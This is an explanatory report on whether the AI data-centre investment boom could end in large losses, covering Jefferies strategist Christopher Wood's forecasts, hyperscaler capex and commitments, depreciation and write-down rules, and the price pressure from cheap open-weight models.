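# Could the AI Investment Boom End in Large Losses, and Could Cheap Open-Weight Models Cause Them?

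## What is the warning, and what does "capital destruction" mean?

The AI investment boom is the surge of spending, since around 2023, on chips, data centres and power equipment to build and run AI systems. Most of the money comes from a few large American technology companies, which by mid-2026 expected to spend roughly $700 billion that year. In July 2026 Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at the broker Jefferies, forecast that the most likely long-run result would be "massive capital destruction in the US", with customers going to cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks 'Massive Capital Destruction' as China Gains Edge* (2026) and IANS's *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026) reported the forecast, which Wood made in GREED & fear, a weekly newsletter for investors.

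Wood's forecast is a broker's opinion, not a finding. Wood advises investors, and press accounts of the newsletter give no probability for the loss and no calculation of its size. Readers can still check each part of the argument, but they need a few terms defined first.

### Models, tokens and hyperscalers

The systems at issue are large language models, which write text and computer code by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and sell access to them.

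Most frontier developers keep their models' weights secret, so customers can use these closed models only through the developer or a licensed partner. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, so anyone with the hardware can download and run it. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Wood and many journalists call these models "open-source", which is a little loose, because developers often withhold the training data and code needed to rebuild them.

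An open-weight model is free to download, but a company that wants to use one must buy chips, rent them, or pay a hosting firm that has them. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and sellers price it by the token, a unit of text equal to a short word or part of one. In November 2025, a million tokens of output cost $15 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $2.50 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, according to *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025), a commentary from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute.

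Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies that own most data centres, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment.

### The layers of the industry

Analysts usually picture the industry as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom. Nvidia and AMD design the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory that goes with them. Data centres come next, and belong to hyperscalers and to smaller specialists, or neoclouds, such as CoreWeave. Models are above the data centres, and applications, such as coding assistants and customer-service systems, are at the top. The boundaries of the stack are partly a matter of judgement. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), a study of American and Chinese strengths in each layer,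 also includes gas-turbine manufacturers and telecom equipment providers.

Most of the money enters at the top layer, applications. The application company pays for the model, the model's developer pays for the data centre, and the data centre's owner pays for the chips, so one layer's revenue is a cost to the layer above it. A price cut at the model layer therefore hurts companies that sell models and helps those that build applications on them. Some companies do both, such as Google, which designs chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own products.

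### How the forecast developed

Wood expected a bust before he began to blame Chinese competition for it. Motilal Oswal's *Jefferies analyst warns of AI stock market bubble* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he warned that an "AI capex arms race" among the hyperscalers could end in a "massive overinvestment bust". In his October note, as summarised in Lokmat Times' *Jefferies favours China's AI strategy over US, citing energy advantage* (2025), he said the big companies felt they had to take part for fear that a rival would disrupt them, although nobody could tell who would win and no mass-market "killer app" had appeared. He cited Chinese open-weight models in that note as a reason to prefer the Chinese approach, because entrepreneurs could build cheap, specific applications on top of them.

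In the October note, Wood also thought a bust would have an upside. The cost of inference would collapse and demand would surge, much as a glut of fibre-optic cable after the dotcom crash made broadband cheap and helped online shopping take off. But he noted that fibre lasts about 25 years and an AI chip only three or four, so a glut of chips would have far less time to become useful.

At a conference in Kuala Lumpur the following month, Wood said that nearly all the profit so far had gone to the sellers of "picks and shovels", meaning chips and data centres, and that it was "completely unclear" who would earn a return on the capex itself (Austin, 2025, *Jefferies' Chris Wood called Japan's crash and the U.S. housing bubble*). Hyperscalers had once run businesses that needed few physical assets, each in its own field, but they were now buying enormous quantities of equipment to compete with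 one another. By February 2026, Wood wrote that investors had only just begun to question the returns, a doubt with "huge potential" to grow, according to The Tribune's *Investor concerns over AI Capex returns may grow*.

On 1 May Wood said that AI would turn out more like the airline industry than like the internet, according to Lokmat Times' *Tech giants ramp up AI spending, but returns remain uncertain* (2026). Internet markets such as search and social networking tended to end up with one dominant firm, because each new user made the service more valuable to the others. Airlines buy expensive aircraft to sell seats that passengers regard as much the same. Economists call it commoditisation when products become interchangeable and sellers compete on price alone. The competition Wood cited in May was still largely between American companies, with Google's Gemini taking web traffic from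 OpenAI's ChatGPT.

In June 2026, Wood added Chinese models as a cause of the losses he expected. Z.ai had released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 13 June, and Wood wrote that better-informed people considered it almost equal to Anthropic's models for corporate customers, at a quarter of the cost per token. He admitted to being "no expert" on the point, so the technical premise was hearsay. The Tribune's *Jefferies warns AI malinvestment, not chip supply, will end current tech cycle* (2026) reports the rest of his June argument. Investors would suddenly realise that the hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic could not earn back their spending, and would stop funding it. Circular deals, such as Nvidia financing OpenAI's purchases of Nvidia chips, would then make the drop worse.

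Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and Wood's note warning of "massive capital destruction" followed within days. In it, he wrote that this "has always been" his base case. Press accounts of his earlier notes partly support that claim. Over-investment appears throughout, but the loss of American customers to Chinese models becomes prominent only with GLM-5.2. Earlier in July, he said in Outlook Money's *Jefferies' Christopher Wood Sees India As A Potential Winner* that possibly none of the four hyperscalers would earn a return, but that he did not believe the AI investment cycle was over.

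By October, Wood's emphasis had shifted again, this time to lenders. He repeated the forecast and compared the boom with the housing credit crisis of 2008, because hyperscalers were building data centres in reliance on payments promised by two loss-making tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic. 龙 (2026), in *Jefferies警告"2008时刻"*, a Chinese-language summary of that note, reports that he expected a "major reset" in the not too distant future and thought the credit market would trigger it.

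Austin credits Wood with early calls on the dotcom boom, Japan's credit bubble and the American housing bubble. That record is some evidence of good judgment, but it is hard to assess without knowing which of Wood's predictions failed. A columnist at FT Alphaville, the *Financial Times*' markets blog, was less respectful of the July note, writing that Wood had long offered clients "a sum of all fears" in an "easily ignorable package", as quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Yesterday's Alarmism is Tomorrow's Consensus*. Other analysts share the worry. Chatham House linked cheap Chinese models to the risk of an American bubble in November 2025, and the consultancy Juniper Research did so in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Open weight models are closing the capability gap with frontier models*. The agreement between Juniper and Wood is weaker support than it looks, because both rely on usage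 figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to many competing models and publishes how many tokens each one processes.

### Three meanings of "capital destruction"

Wood's phrase can refer to a fall in share prices, a write-down in company accounts, or real resources spent on assets that nobody needs. Any of these can happen without the others.

A fall in share prices lowers the value of what investors own, but it doesn't stop any machines from working. It reflects a change in expectations about future profits, and those expectations can recover.

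A write-down, or impairment, is an accounting entry that lowers the recorded value of an asset because the company now expects the asset to earn less. No cash leaves the company at that point, because it has already paid for the asset. Until then, the company spreads the purchase cost over the asset's useful life, the number of years it expects to use the asset. DSHR's Blog (2025) reproduces an estimate that five large technology companies would lose $780 billion in combined market value if they spread the cost of their servers over three years, and $1.6 trillion if they spread it over two, even though the servers would do the same work. The estimate assumes that investors would keep paying the same multiple of profit.

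Real resources are wasted when people use steel, labour, electricity and chips to build something whose services hardly anyone wants, even at a price that only just covers the running costs.

A hypothetical data centre shows how the three can differ. A company spends $1 billion on it and expects to earn $250 million a year after running costs for six years, or $1.5 billion in total. On opening day the price of computing drops, and the centre earns only $125 million a year. That comes to $750 million over six years, so the company never recovers a quarter of its outlay, even before allowing for interest. Investors who see this coming sell the shares at once. After one year, with the cost spread evenly over six, the accounts still value the centre at about $833 million, although it will earn only $625 million over the remaining five years. The company should eventually write off the $208 million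 difference. Every server may be busy throughout, and customers get all the computing they wanted at a lower price, so part of the owner's loss is a gain for them.

The $250 million is capital destruction in the most useful sense of the term, which is invested money that will never be earned back, whether or not the accounts show it yet. Share prices give an early but unreliable estimate of this loss, and write-downs give a late one.

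In November 2026, share prices fell without the rest happening. On 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections, a fall in technology shares put the Nasdaq 100 on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, put the day's loss at $3 trillion, and Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens after worst US chip sell-off since 2020* (2026) described the selling in other markets. Investors feared that newly elected Democratic governors would pause the construction of data centres, and they also worried about financing and returns. A pause would make existing data centres scarcer, which is close to the opposite of a glut. Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out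 Computing Power* (2026) noted that a week later, companies that rent out AI chips were reporting customers lined up for years, even as analysts trimmed their forecasts of how much the industry would build.

Wood's wording mainly suggests stock market losses. The July sentence forecasts the outcome "in market terms", which the IANS report interprets as losses in American shares. The June note, however, is about companies that cannot earn back what they spend, which is a claim about cash. Neither version depends on data centres standing empty, and the October 2025 note predicted that demand would surge after the bust.

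### The four links

The warning is a chain of four claims, and each one depends on those before it.

1. The spending needs large future profits. Wood's May note projected that capex would take 92 percent of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41 percent in 2023, so they are relying on income that has yet to arrive.
2. Cheap models take the customers. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, moved many of his daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its launch, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Cheap Chinese AI Models* (2026). Companies had begun to shift even before that model appeared, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported, and by mid-July the top Chinese models on OpenRouter were processing about five times as many tokens as the top American ones.
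3. Prices fall below what the spending needs. Wood wrote in July that, with token prices collapsing, investors could no longer assume that large language models would ever be profitable. The comparison that matters is with costs, since a developer whose cost per token falls as fast as its price keeps its margin.
4. The assets lose their value. Jawad Jahan, an analyst at Juniper Research, put this step in a sentence that Pipeline, a trade publication, carried: if the trend continues, "the inference revenue underwriting the Western datacentre build-out weakens", and so does the financing that rests on it.

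The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its claims. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. But large losses do not require the whole chain. Companies can build too much, as Wood feared in September 2025, and cheap models would then have made the losses worse without having caused them.

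The main rival view denies that falling model prices would make data centres worthless. Open-weight models also need chips and electricity, so a customer who leaves a closed model may keep renting the same computing power. MacroMicro, an economic research site, separates the pricing power of companies that sell models from total demand for computing. On this view, open-weight competition moves profits from one layer of the industry to another without reducing the total.

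## What must AI data centres earn, and when are they written down?

Company accounts and some arithmetic are enough to test the first claim in Wood's chain, that the spending needs large future profits. Any loss could take years to appear in those accounts, because a company can report profits on equipment that will never pay for itself.

### Spending in 2025, 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their planned spending for 2026 rose during the first half of that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' guidance (the spending forecasts they give investors) at three dates.

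| Guidance for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given in January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 640 or more |
| Given in July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| Given in October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Jefferies put the four companies' 2026 total at $695 billion in July. By the end of that month, the companies' own guidance came to as much as $745 billion (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). The total dropped slightly in October because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion when outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because the companies wanted to spend less.

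In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies together spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That brought the total for the first nine months to over $515 billion, so they would have to spend about $205 billion more by the end of December to reach the bottom of their guidance.

The companies gave investors no spending figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, though this is one commentator's extrapolation. It would mean growth of about 37 percent, less than half the 2026 rate.

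Some of this money has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, about $51 billion went to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the rest to its retail business and other parts of the company.

The spending now takes most of the cash these businesses produce. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate, minus its capital expenditure. The four companies' combined free cash flow was about $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and it was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's management told investors, "We can fund this plan." Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in the quarter, and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It raised more than the difference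 by selling bonds and new shares.

### Promises to spend more

Capital expenditure covers what a company has already bought. A purchase commitment is a signed contract to pay for servers, power or buildings later, and it stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to such purchases and to future leases, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (凤凰网, 2026) divides the same count into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases.

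华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元* put the total at nearly $2.4 trillion at the end of July, but it left out Oracle, so the figures for single companies are easier to compare. Between the two counts, Alphabet's commitments rose from $902 billion to over $1 trillion, nearly eight times their level a year before. Meta's rose from nearly $700 billion to over $800 billion. Almost half of Meta's new total is for data-centre leases that have not begun, some with payments spread over 30 years.

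The totals for Alphabet and Amazon include licences for media content, Meta's includes consumer hardware, and Microsoft's purchase figures date from June. The totals leave out existing debt and leases that have already started. Adding the $3 trillion to the annual spending figures would count much of the money twice, because it will become capital expenditure as suppliers deliver.

Alphabet's quarterly filing of 28 October gives the most detail. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet started. Alphabet also gave $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees, under which it pays for other companies' data centres and power equipment if their tenants fail to. Its customers have signed contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue. The purchase commitments and leases come to nearly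 twice that amount, although advertisers, who provide most of Alphabet's income, do not sign contracts years ahead.

A company can cut its capital budget within a few months if demand disappoints, but it can't easily cancel contracts that run past 2031. If cheap models took customers away in 2028, it would still owe payments on those contracts.

### What $100 billion of servers must earn

An investor who pays for servers wants the money back, plus a return for as long as it stays invested. Suppose this required return, called the cost of capital, is 10 percent a year. If the servers earn the same amount every year, they must earn their cost multiplied by r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) each year, where r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years the servers last.

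For servers costing $100 billion that last five years, this comes to $26.4 billion a year. After one year the owner needs to recover $110 billion, and the servers have earned $26.4 billion, which leaves $83.6 billion. The balance falls to $65.6 billion, $45.8 billion and $24 billion over the next three years, and the fifth year's earnings clear it. Servers with a shorter life have to earn more each year.

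| Years the servers last | Needed each year at a 10% cost of capital | Cost charged to the accounts each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $40.2 billion | $33.3 billion |
| 4 | $31.5 billion | $25.0 billion |
| 5 | $26.4 billion | $20.0 billion |
| 6 | $23.0 billion | $16.7 billion |

The middle column shows what must remain after the owner has paid for power, staff and the building. It assumes that earnings stay level, which is optimistic because computing tends to get cheaper. If earnings fell by a fifth every year, five-year servers would have to earn $37.7 billion in their first year to pay back the same investment.

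Real spending includes buildings, which last longer than servers. About 65 percent of what Alphabet spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and 35 percent on data centres. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, the midpoint of their guidance, with the same split and buildings that last 20 years. They would then have to earn about $155 billion a year on that year's spending if servers last five years, and about $221 billion if servers last three. These figures are slightly too high because they treat Amazon's warehouses as data centres, but the $66 billion difference between them comes entirely from how long the servers last.

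Alphabet is the easiest company to check. Its quarterly figures imply that it spent about $91 billion in 2025, so on the five-year assumption it needs to earn about $19 billion a year from that spending. Google Cloud, which rents out Alphabet's computing, made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $3.6 billion a year before, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That increase comes to about $30 billion a year after running costs and depreciation. On this rough measure, Alphabet is earning enough to justify its 2025 spending.

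The comparison could be off in either direction. Some of Alphabet's servers run Search and other products whose profits appear elsewhere. Some of the cloud profit comes from selling chips outright, and some may come from AI developers who are spending their investors' money. The bigger uncertainty is 2026. Spending of $200 billion requires about $42.5 billion a year, more than twice as much, and much of the equipment has barely begun to earn anything.

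Meta's case depends on future cost cuts. In October it told investors that Muse, its AI system, needs a lot of computing to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this would make it profitable once revenue has grown.

### The estimate for the whole industry

In October, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) made a similar calculation for AI data centres worldwide. It concluded that their owners would need $8.5 trillion in total revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12 percent return on the money invested, but forecast that they would receive no more than $3.6 trillion. That leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*).

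Gartner expects AI providers to invest nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. It also expects less than half of AI revenue to go to companies that own significant infrastructure, because most companies founded to sell AI rent their computing (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*). If spending continues at the current pace, Gartner says, more than $3.5 trillion of it could face write-downs by the end of 2030, and more than $4 trillion through 2032. Gartner has not forecast that companies will write off these sums.

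There are three reasons to treat the size of the gap with caution. The first is that the published numbers are hard to reconcile. Hong reports that Gartner expects total AI revenue to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, and that companies will book at most 30 percent of it against the underlying investment. That would be at most about $1.3 trillion, far below $3.6 trillion. The figures may measure different things, such as annual and cumulative revenue, but Gartner does not explain the difference in its public statement.

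Another is the cut-off date. Gartner projects that annual spending will approach $2 trillion by 2030, so much of the equipment would be nearly new when the calculation ends and would have had little time to earn back its cost. If the $8.5 trillion includes the full price of these late purchases, part of the gap is due to timing. Gartner says the 12 percent return would arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest, so investors might still get their return, but two years late.

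The revenue forecast may also be too low. Gartner estimates that customers will spend $66 billion on renting computing hardware designed for AI in 2027, and $174 billion in 2030. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue doubled over the past year to $30.7 billion, an annualised increase of about $62 billion, which Xinhua attributes to demand for AI infrastructure and services. Both figures could be right, because Google Cloud also sells products outside Gartner's category, such as ordinary storage and office software. Still, it would be surprising if worldwide spending on AI hardware rental in 2027 were only about as large as Google Cloud's growth in 2026.

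Even so, current revenue is far below what Gartner says the owners need. Spread evenly over 2025 to 2030, $8.5 trillion is about $1.4 trillion a year. Google Cloud's sales, including those unrelated to AI, are running at about $123 billion a year. Adding the sales of frontier developers such as OpenAI would count much of the money twice, because developers pay the cloud companies for computing. Amazon's management believes that AWS can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue in five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. Since that is after 2030, both Amazon's forecast and Gartner's could be right.

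Gartner's estimate of this gap does not assume that customers switch to Chinese models. Cheap models would widen it if they reduced data-centre owners' earnings, but on Gartner's numbers the owners would fall short anyway. The shortfall would affect some owners much more than others. Gartner thinks hyperscalers could fund AI investment from their other businesses for years, but it predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030.

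### How long does an AI chip last?

Depreciation, the yearly charge for an asset, depends on the asset's assumed useful life, which companies choose subject to audit. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the choices of Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and CoreWeave. Alphabet generally uses six years for servers and networking equipment, and seven to 40 years for data centres.

An AI chip can keep working long after it stops being worth running. Each new generation does more computing with the same electricity, which lowers what customers will pay to rent the old one. A chip's economic life ends when its rent no longer covers power and upkeep. It can end sooner where electricity is scarce, because an owner may remove a working chip to free up power for a better one.

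Companies lengthened their depreciation schedules before most of the AI spending began. Microsoft went from four years to six for its servers in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon went from five years to six in 2024, but a year later it moved some of its servers and networking equipment back to five, citing faster AI development in its annual report. It also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. In January 2025, as Amazon's shorter schedule took effect, Meta, which buys much the same equipment, lengthened its own schedule to five and a half years, reducing its depreciation for that year by about $2.9 billion.

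Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two to three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Wood's figure of three or four years is a little longer. In a note to analysts, Nvidia replied to critics that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they stay in service that long, and that chips it first sold in 2020 were still heavily used. Both sides had a financial interest, since Burry held positions that would gain if Nvidia's shares fell and Nvidia sells the chips.

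The two sides are partly talking about different things. A six-year-old chip can be in use all day and still earn only a small part of what it earned when new, so high use doesn't prove that the owner will recover its cost. Rental prices for older chips would be better evidence.

The depreciation schedule determines how quickly the spending lowers reported profits. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 114 percent higher than a year earlier, but its depreciation rose by only 49 percent, to $8.4 billion. Of the $51.4 billion it spent in the quarter, about $33 billion would have gone on servers and networking equipment, assuming the 65 percent share. Spread over six years, this adds about $1.4 billion to each quarter's costs. The buildings, spread over 20 years, add about $0.2 billion. The $51.4 billion therefore lowers reported profit by about $1.6 billion a quarter,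 starting only when the equipment goes into use.

If a company depreciates its servers evenly over six years but they stop earning after three, half of their cost is still on the books. The company then has to decide whether to write them down.

### The American test for a write-down

American accounting rules do not require a company to revalue its servers every quarter. The company must complete a sequence of steps before it writes down equipment that it intends to keep using.

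1. The company looks for a warning sign that the equipment may not earn back its recorded value, such as a steep fall in its market price, the loss of a major customer or a plan to retire it early. Without a warning sign there is no test.
2. It groups the equipment with whatever other assets it needs to earn money. The group has to be the smallest one whose income is largely independent of the rest of the company.
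3. It adds up all the cash it expects the group to bring in, after running costs, over the rest of its life. It does not discount this cash, so a dollar due in four years counts as much as a dollar today. If the sum is at least as large as the recorded value, the test ends there and the recorded value stays as it was.
4. If the sum is smaller, the company cuts the recorded value to fair value, which is roughly what a buyer would pay in an orderly sale. The cut counts as a loss in that quarter, and the company cannot reverse it later, even if the market recovers.

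Suppose a company has a cluster of AI servers on its books at $8 billion. Computing prices drop, and the cluster would now sell for only $6 billion. The company still expects the cluster to bring in $9 billion in cash over its remaining four years. Because that is more than the $8 billion on its books, the company reports no loss.

The test is lenient even if the company's forecast is right. If the $9 billion comes in evenly over four years, it is worth only about $7.1 billion today at a 10 percent cost of capital, less than the recorded $8 billion. A buyer who offers $6 billion either wants a higher return or expects less income.

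A year later, prices have dropped again. For simplicity, the recorded value is still $8 billion and the market value is still $6 billion, but the company now expects only $7 billion in cash. Because that is less than the recorded value, the company must cut the recorded value to $6 billion and report a $2 billion loss. Expected cash fell by a little over a fifth, and the reported loss went from nothing to $2 billion in a single quarter. In reality, the market value would probably have dropped too, making the loss larger.

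Losses therefore tend to appear in accounts late and all at once. A company can spread out a loss by shortening the equipment's useful life, as Amazon did. If it decided that the cluster would last two more years instead of four, it would charge $4 billion a year in depreciation instead of $2 billion, and the loss would reduce its profits over two years.

The grouping in the second step favours large companies. A hyperscaler may run search, advertising and cloud services on the same pool of machines, so income from its strong businesses can keep weak equipment from failing the test. A neocloud that built a site for one customer has no other income from that site to count if the customer leaves.

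Accounting rules are stricter for shares than for servers. Companies must revalue many of their shareholdings every quarter, so a fall in the price of an AI company can reduce its corporate shareholders' profits long before a fall in the price of computing leads server owners to write down their equipment. In the third quarter, for example, Alphabet's net income fell by 24 percent, largely because of an $8.7 billion loss on shares it owns in other companies.

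### Write-downs so far

Two write-downs in 2026 had some connection with AI data centres, but neither was on AI chips. In November the Japanese investment group SoftBank wrote down power generation equipment by $3.7 billion. Scott (2026), in *SoftBank's $3.7 Billion Write-Down Signals Deeper Pain Ahead For Neocloud Sector*, reported that the write-down raised questions about demand for AI infrastructure. A company can lose money on generators because it paid too much, a site is late or nobody needs the site any more, and only the last reason would support Wood.

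IREN, which mined Bitcoin before it moved into AI data centres, reported an impairment of $638.8 million in August. This made up most of its $702.6 million loss for the year but was largely for older mining equipment (Scott, 2026). Shares in similar companies, including Applied Digital and Core Scientific, also fell.

Together the two write-downs total about $4.3 billion, less than 1 percent of the four largest spenders' outlay in the first nine months of 2026. Their small size is weak evidence that the investment is sound, because most of the equipment is new and can easily pass an impairment test while it stays busy. The first real signs of trouble would more likely be a hyperscaler shortening the useful life it assumes for its servers, or a write-down at a neocloud that has lost its main customer.

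## How can a free model take away a paid model's profit?

AI models cost a lot to create but little to run. A developer pays for researchers, experiments and a training run before it has any customers, and it can't get that money back by shutting the service down. Once the model is trained, each request uses only some chip time and electricity. To make a profit, the developer has to charge well over the running cost for long enough to recover what it spent at the start. An open-weight model of similar quality can push the price down before then.

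### How hosts cap the price

A closed model has one seller, apart from the cloud companies that resell it on the developer's terms. As long as nothing else does the job as well, the developer can charge according to what the work is worth to customers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. These hosts did not pay for the training, so they only need to cover their own costs and earn a return on their equipment.

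Suppose a host rents a server for $30 an hour, and the server generates 10 million tokens an hour. Each million tokens costs the host $3. If the host charges $8, it makes $5 on every million, so a second host can charge $6 and a third $5 and still make a profit. Hosts stop undercutting each other when the price is only a little above $3.

Suppose a closed model of the same quality also costs $3 per million tokens to run, and its developer has been charging $15. Some customers will pay $5 or $6 to avoid the trouble of switching, but few will keep paying $15 for work they can get for just over $3. The margin the developer was using to pay for training drops from $12 per million tokens to $2 or $3.

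The cap also helps customers who never use the open-weight model, because they can point to its price when they negotiate. Dubach wrote in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that open weights put a ceiling on prices "even if most users never self-host". *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, describes the same limit for R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Because anyone could serve R1, no single vendor could set its price, and the cost of renting chips limited it.

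This mechanism works only if enough hosts compete. The download page for Moonshot AI's newest model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot's own licence. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than any single AI chip can hold, so a host needs a large cluster to run even one copy. Competition will be weaker if few hosts have such clusters, or if a licence restricts commercial hosting. A closed developer can also earn more than its running costs under the price cap if its own model is cheaper to run. In the example, a developer that spends $1.50 per million tokens to run its model would still earn $1.50 per million at a price of $3.

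### What a few months without a rival are worth

The cap applies only once an open-weight model is good enough, so the developer's profit depends on how long it has the market to itself. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion creating a model. The model earns $400 million a month after running costs until an open-weight model matches it, then 40 percent of that, or $160 million a month. The developer replaces the model after twelve months, and it earns nothing after that.

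| Months before an open-weight model matches it | Earned before the match | Earned after the match | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.20 billion | $1.44 billion | –$0.36 billion |
| 4.5 | $1.80 billion | $1.20 billion | 0 |
| 6 | $2.40 billion | $0.96 billion | +$0.36 billion |
| 9 | $3.60 billion | $0.48 billion | +$1.08 billion |

Each month of delay before a free model matches the paid one is worth $240 million to the developer, and the paid model breaks even if it goes unmatched for four and a half months. These figures are invented, since developers don't publish accounts for single models, and the result is very sensitive to the assumption that the developer keeps 40 percent of its monthly earnings after the match. If it kept 60 percent, the model would need less than one month unmatched to break even. If it kept 20 percent, the model would need more than six.

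The profit also depends on the model lasting twelve months. If its developer has to replace it after seven, it earns at most $2.8 billion and loses money even if no open-weight model ever matches it. Closed rivals can force a replacement that early, but they threaten prices less than hosts of open-weight models do, because they have to recover their own training costs and so have a reason to charge more.

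### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure the capability gap by finding how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

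The 93-day count overstates how long Fable 5.1 went unmatched, because it keeps rising until a better open-weight model comes out. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. In the example, a model matched after about two months loses $0.6 billion. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

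Most other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects several of its own in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models can break into computer systems. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined 17 sets of tests, eight of which have questions that are not public.

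| Measured by | What the tests cover | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning (furniture assembly) | September 2026 | About 7 |
| AISI | Cyber skills | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public sets of tests | After January 2025 | 4–6 |
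| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private sets of tests | After January 2025 | 8–10 |

In the example, a gap of three months means a loss and a gap of eight months means a profit of more than $0.8 billion, so the result depends on which measure of the gap is used. The private tests may better reflect what customers experience, because developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, but not towards questions they have never seen. There is also a gap in cyber skills, though these matter less to most customers. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but still well short of the best closed American ones. AISI found a similar gap, although it had measured six to ten months in earlier tests.

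The measurements also disagree about the past. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used Artificial Analysis scores and found that V3 only equalled the older Claude 3 Opus, which put it 9.8 months behind. That was the widest gap on record, and the narrowest was 2.2 months. The LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, only a month after V3.

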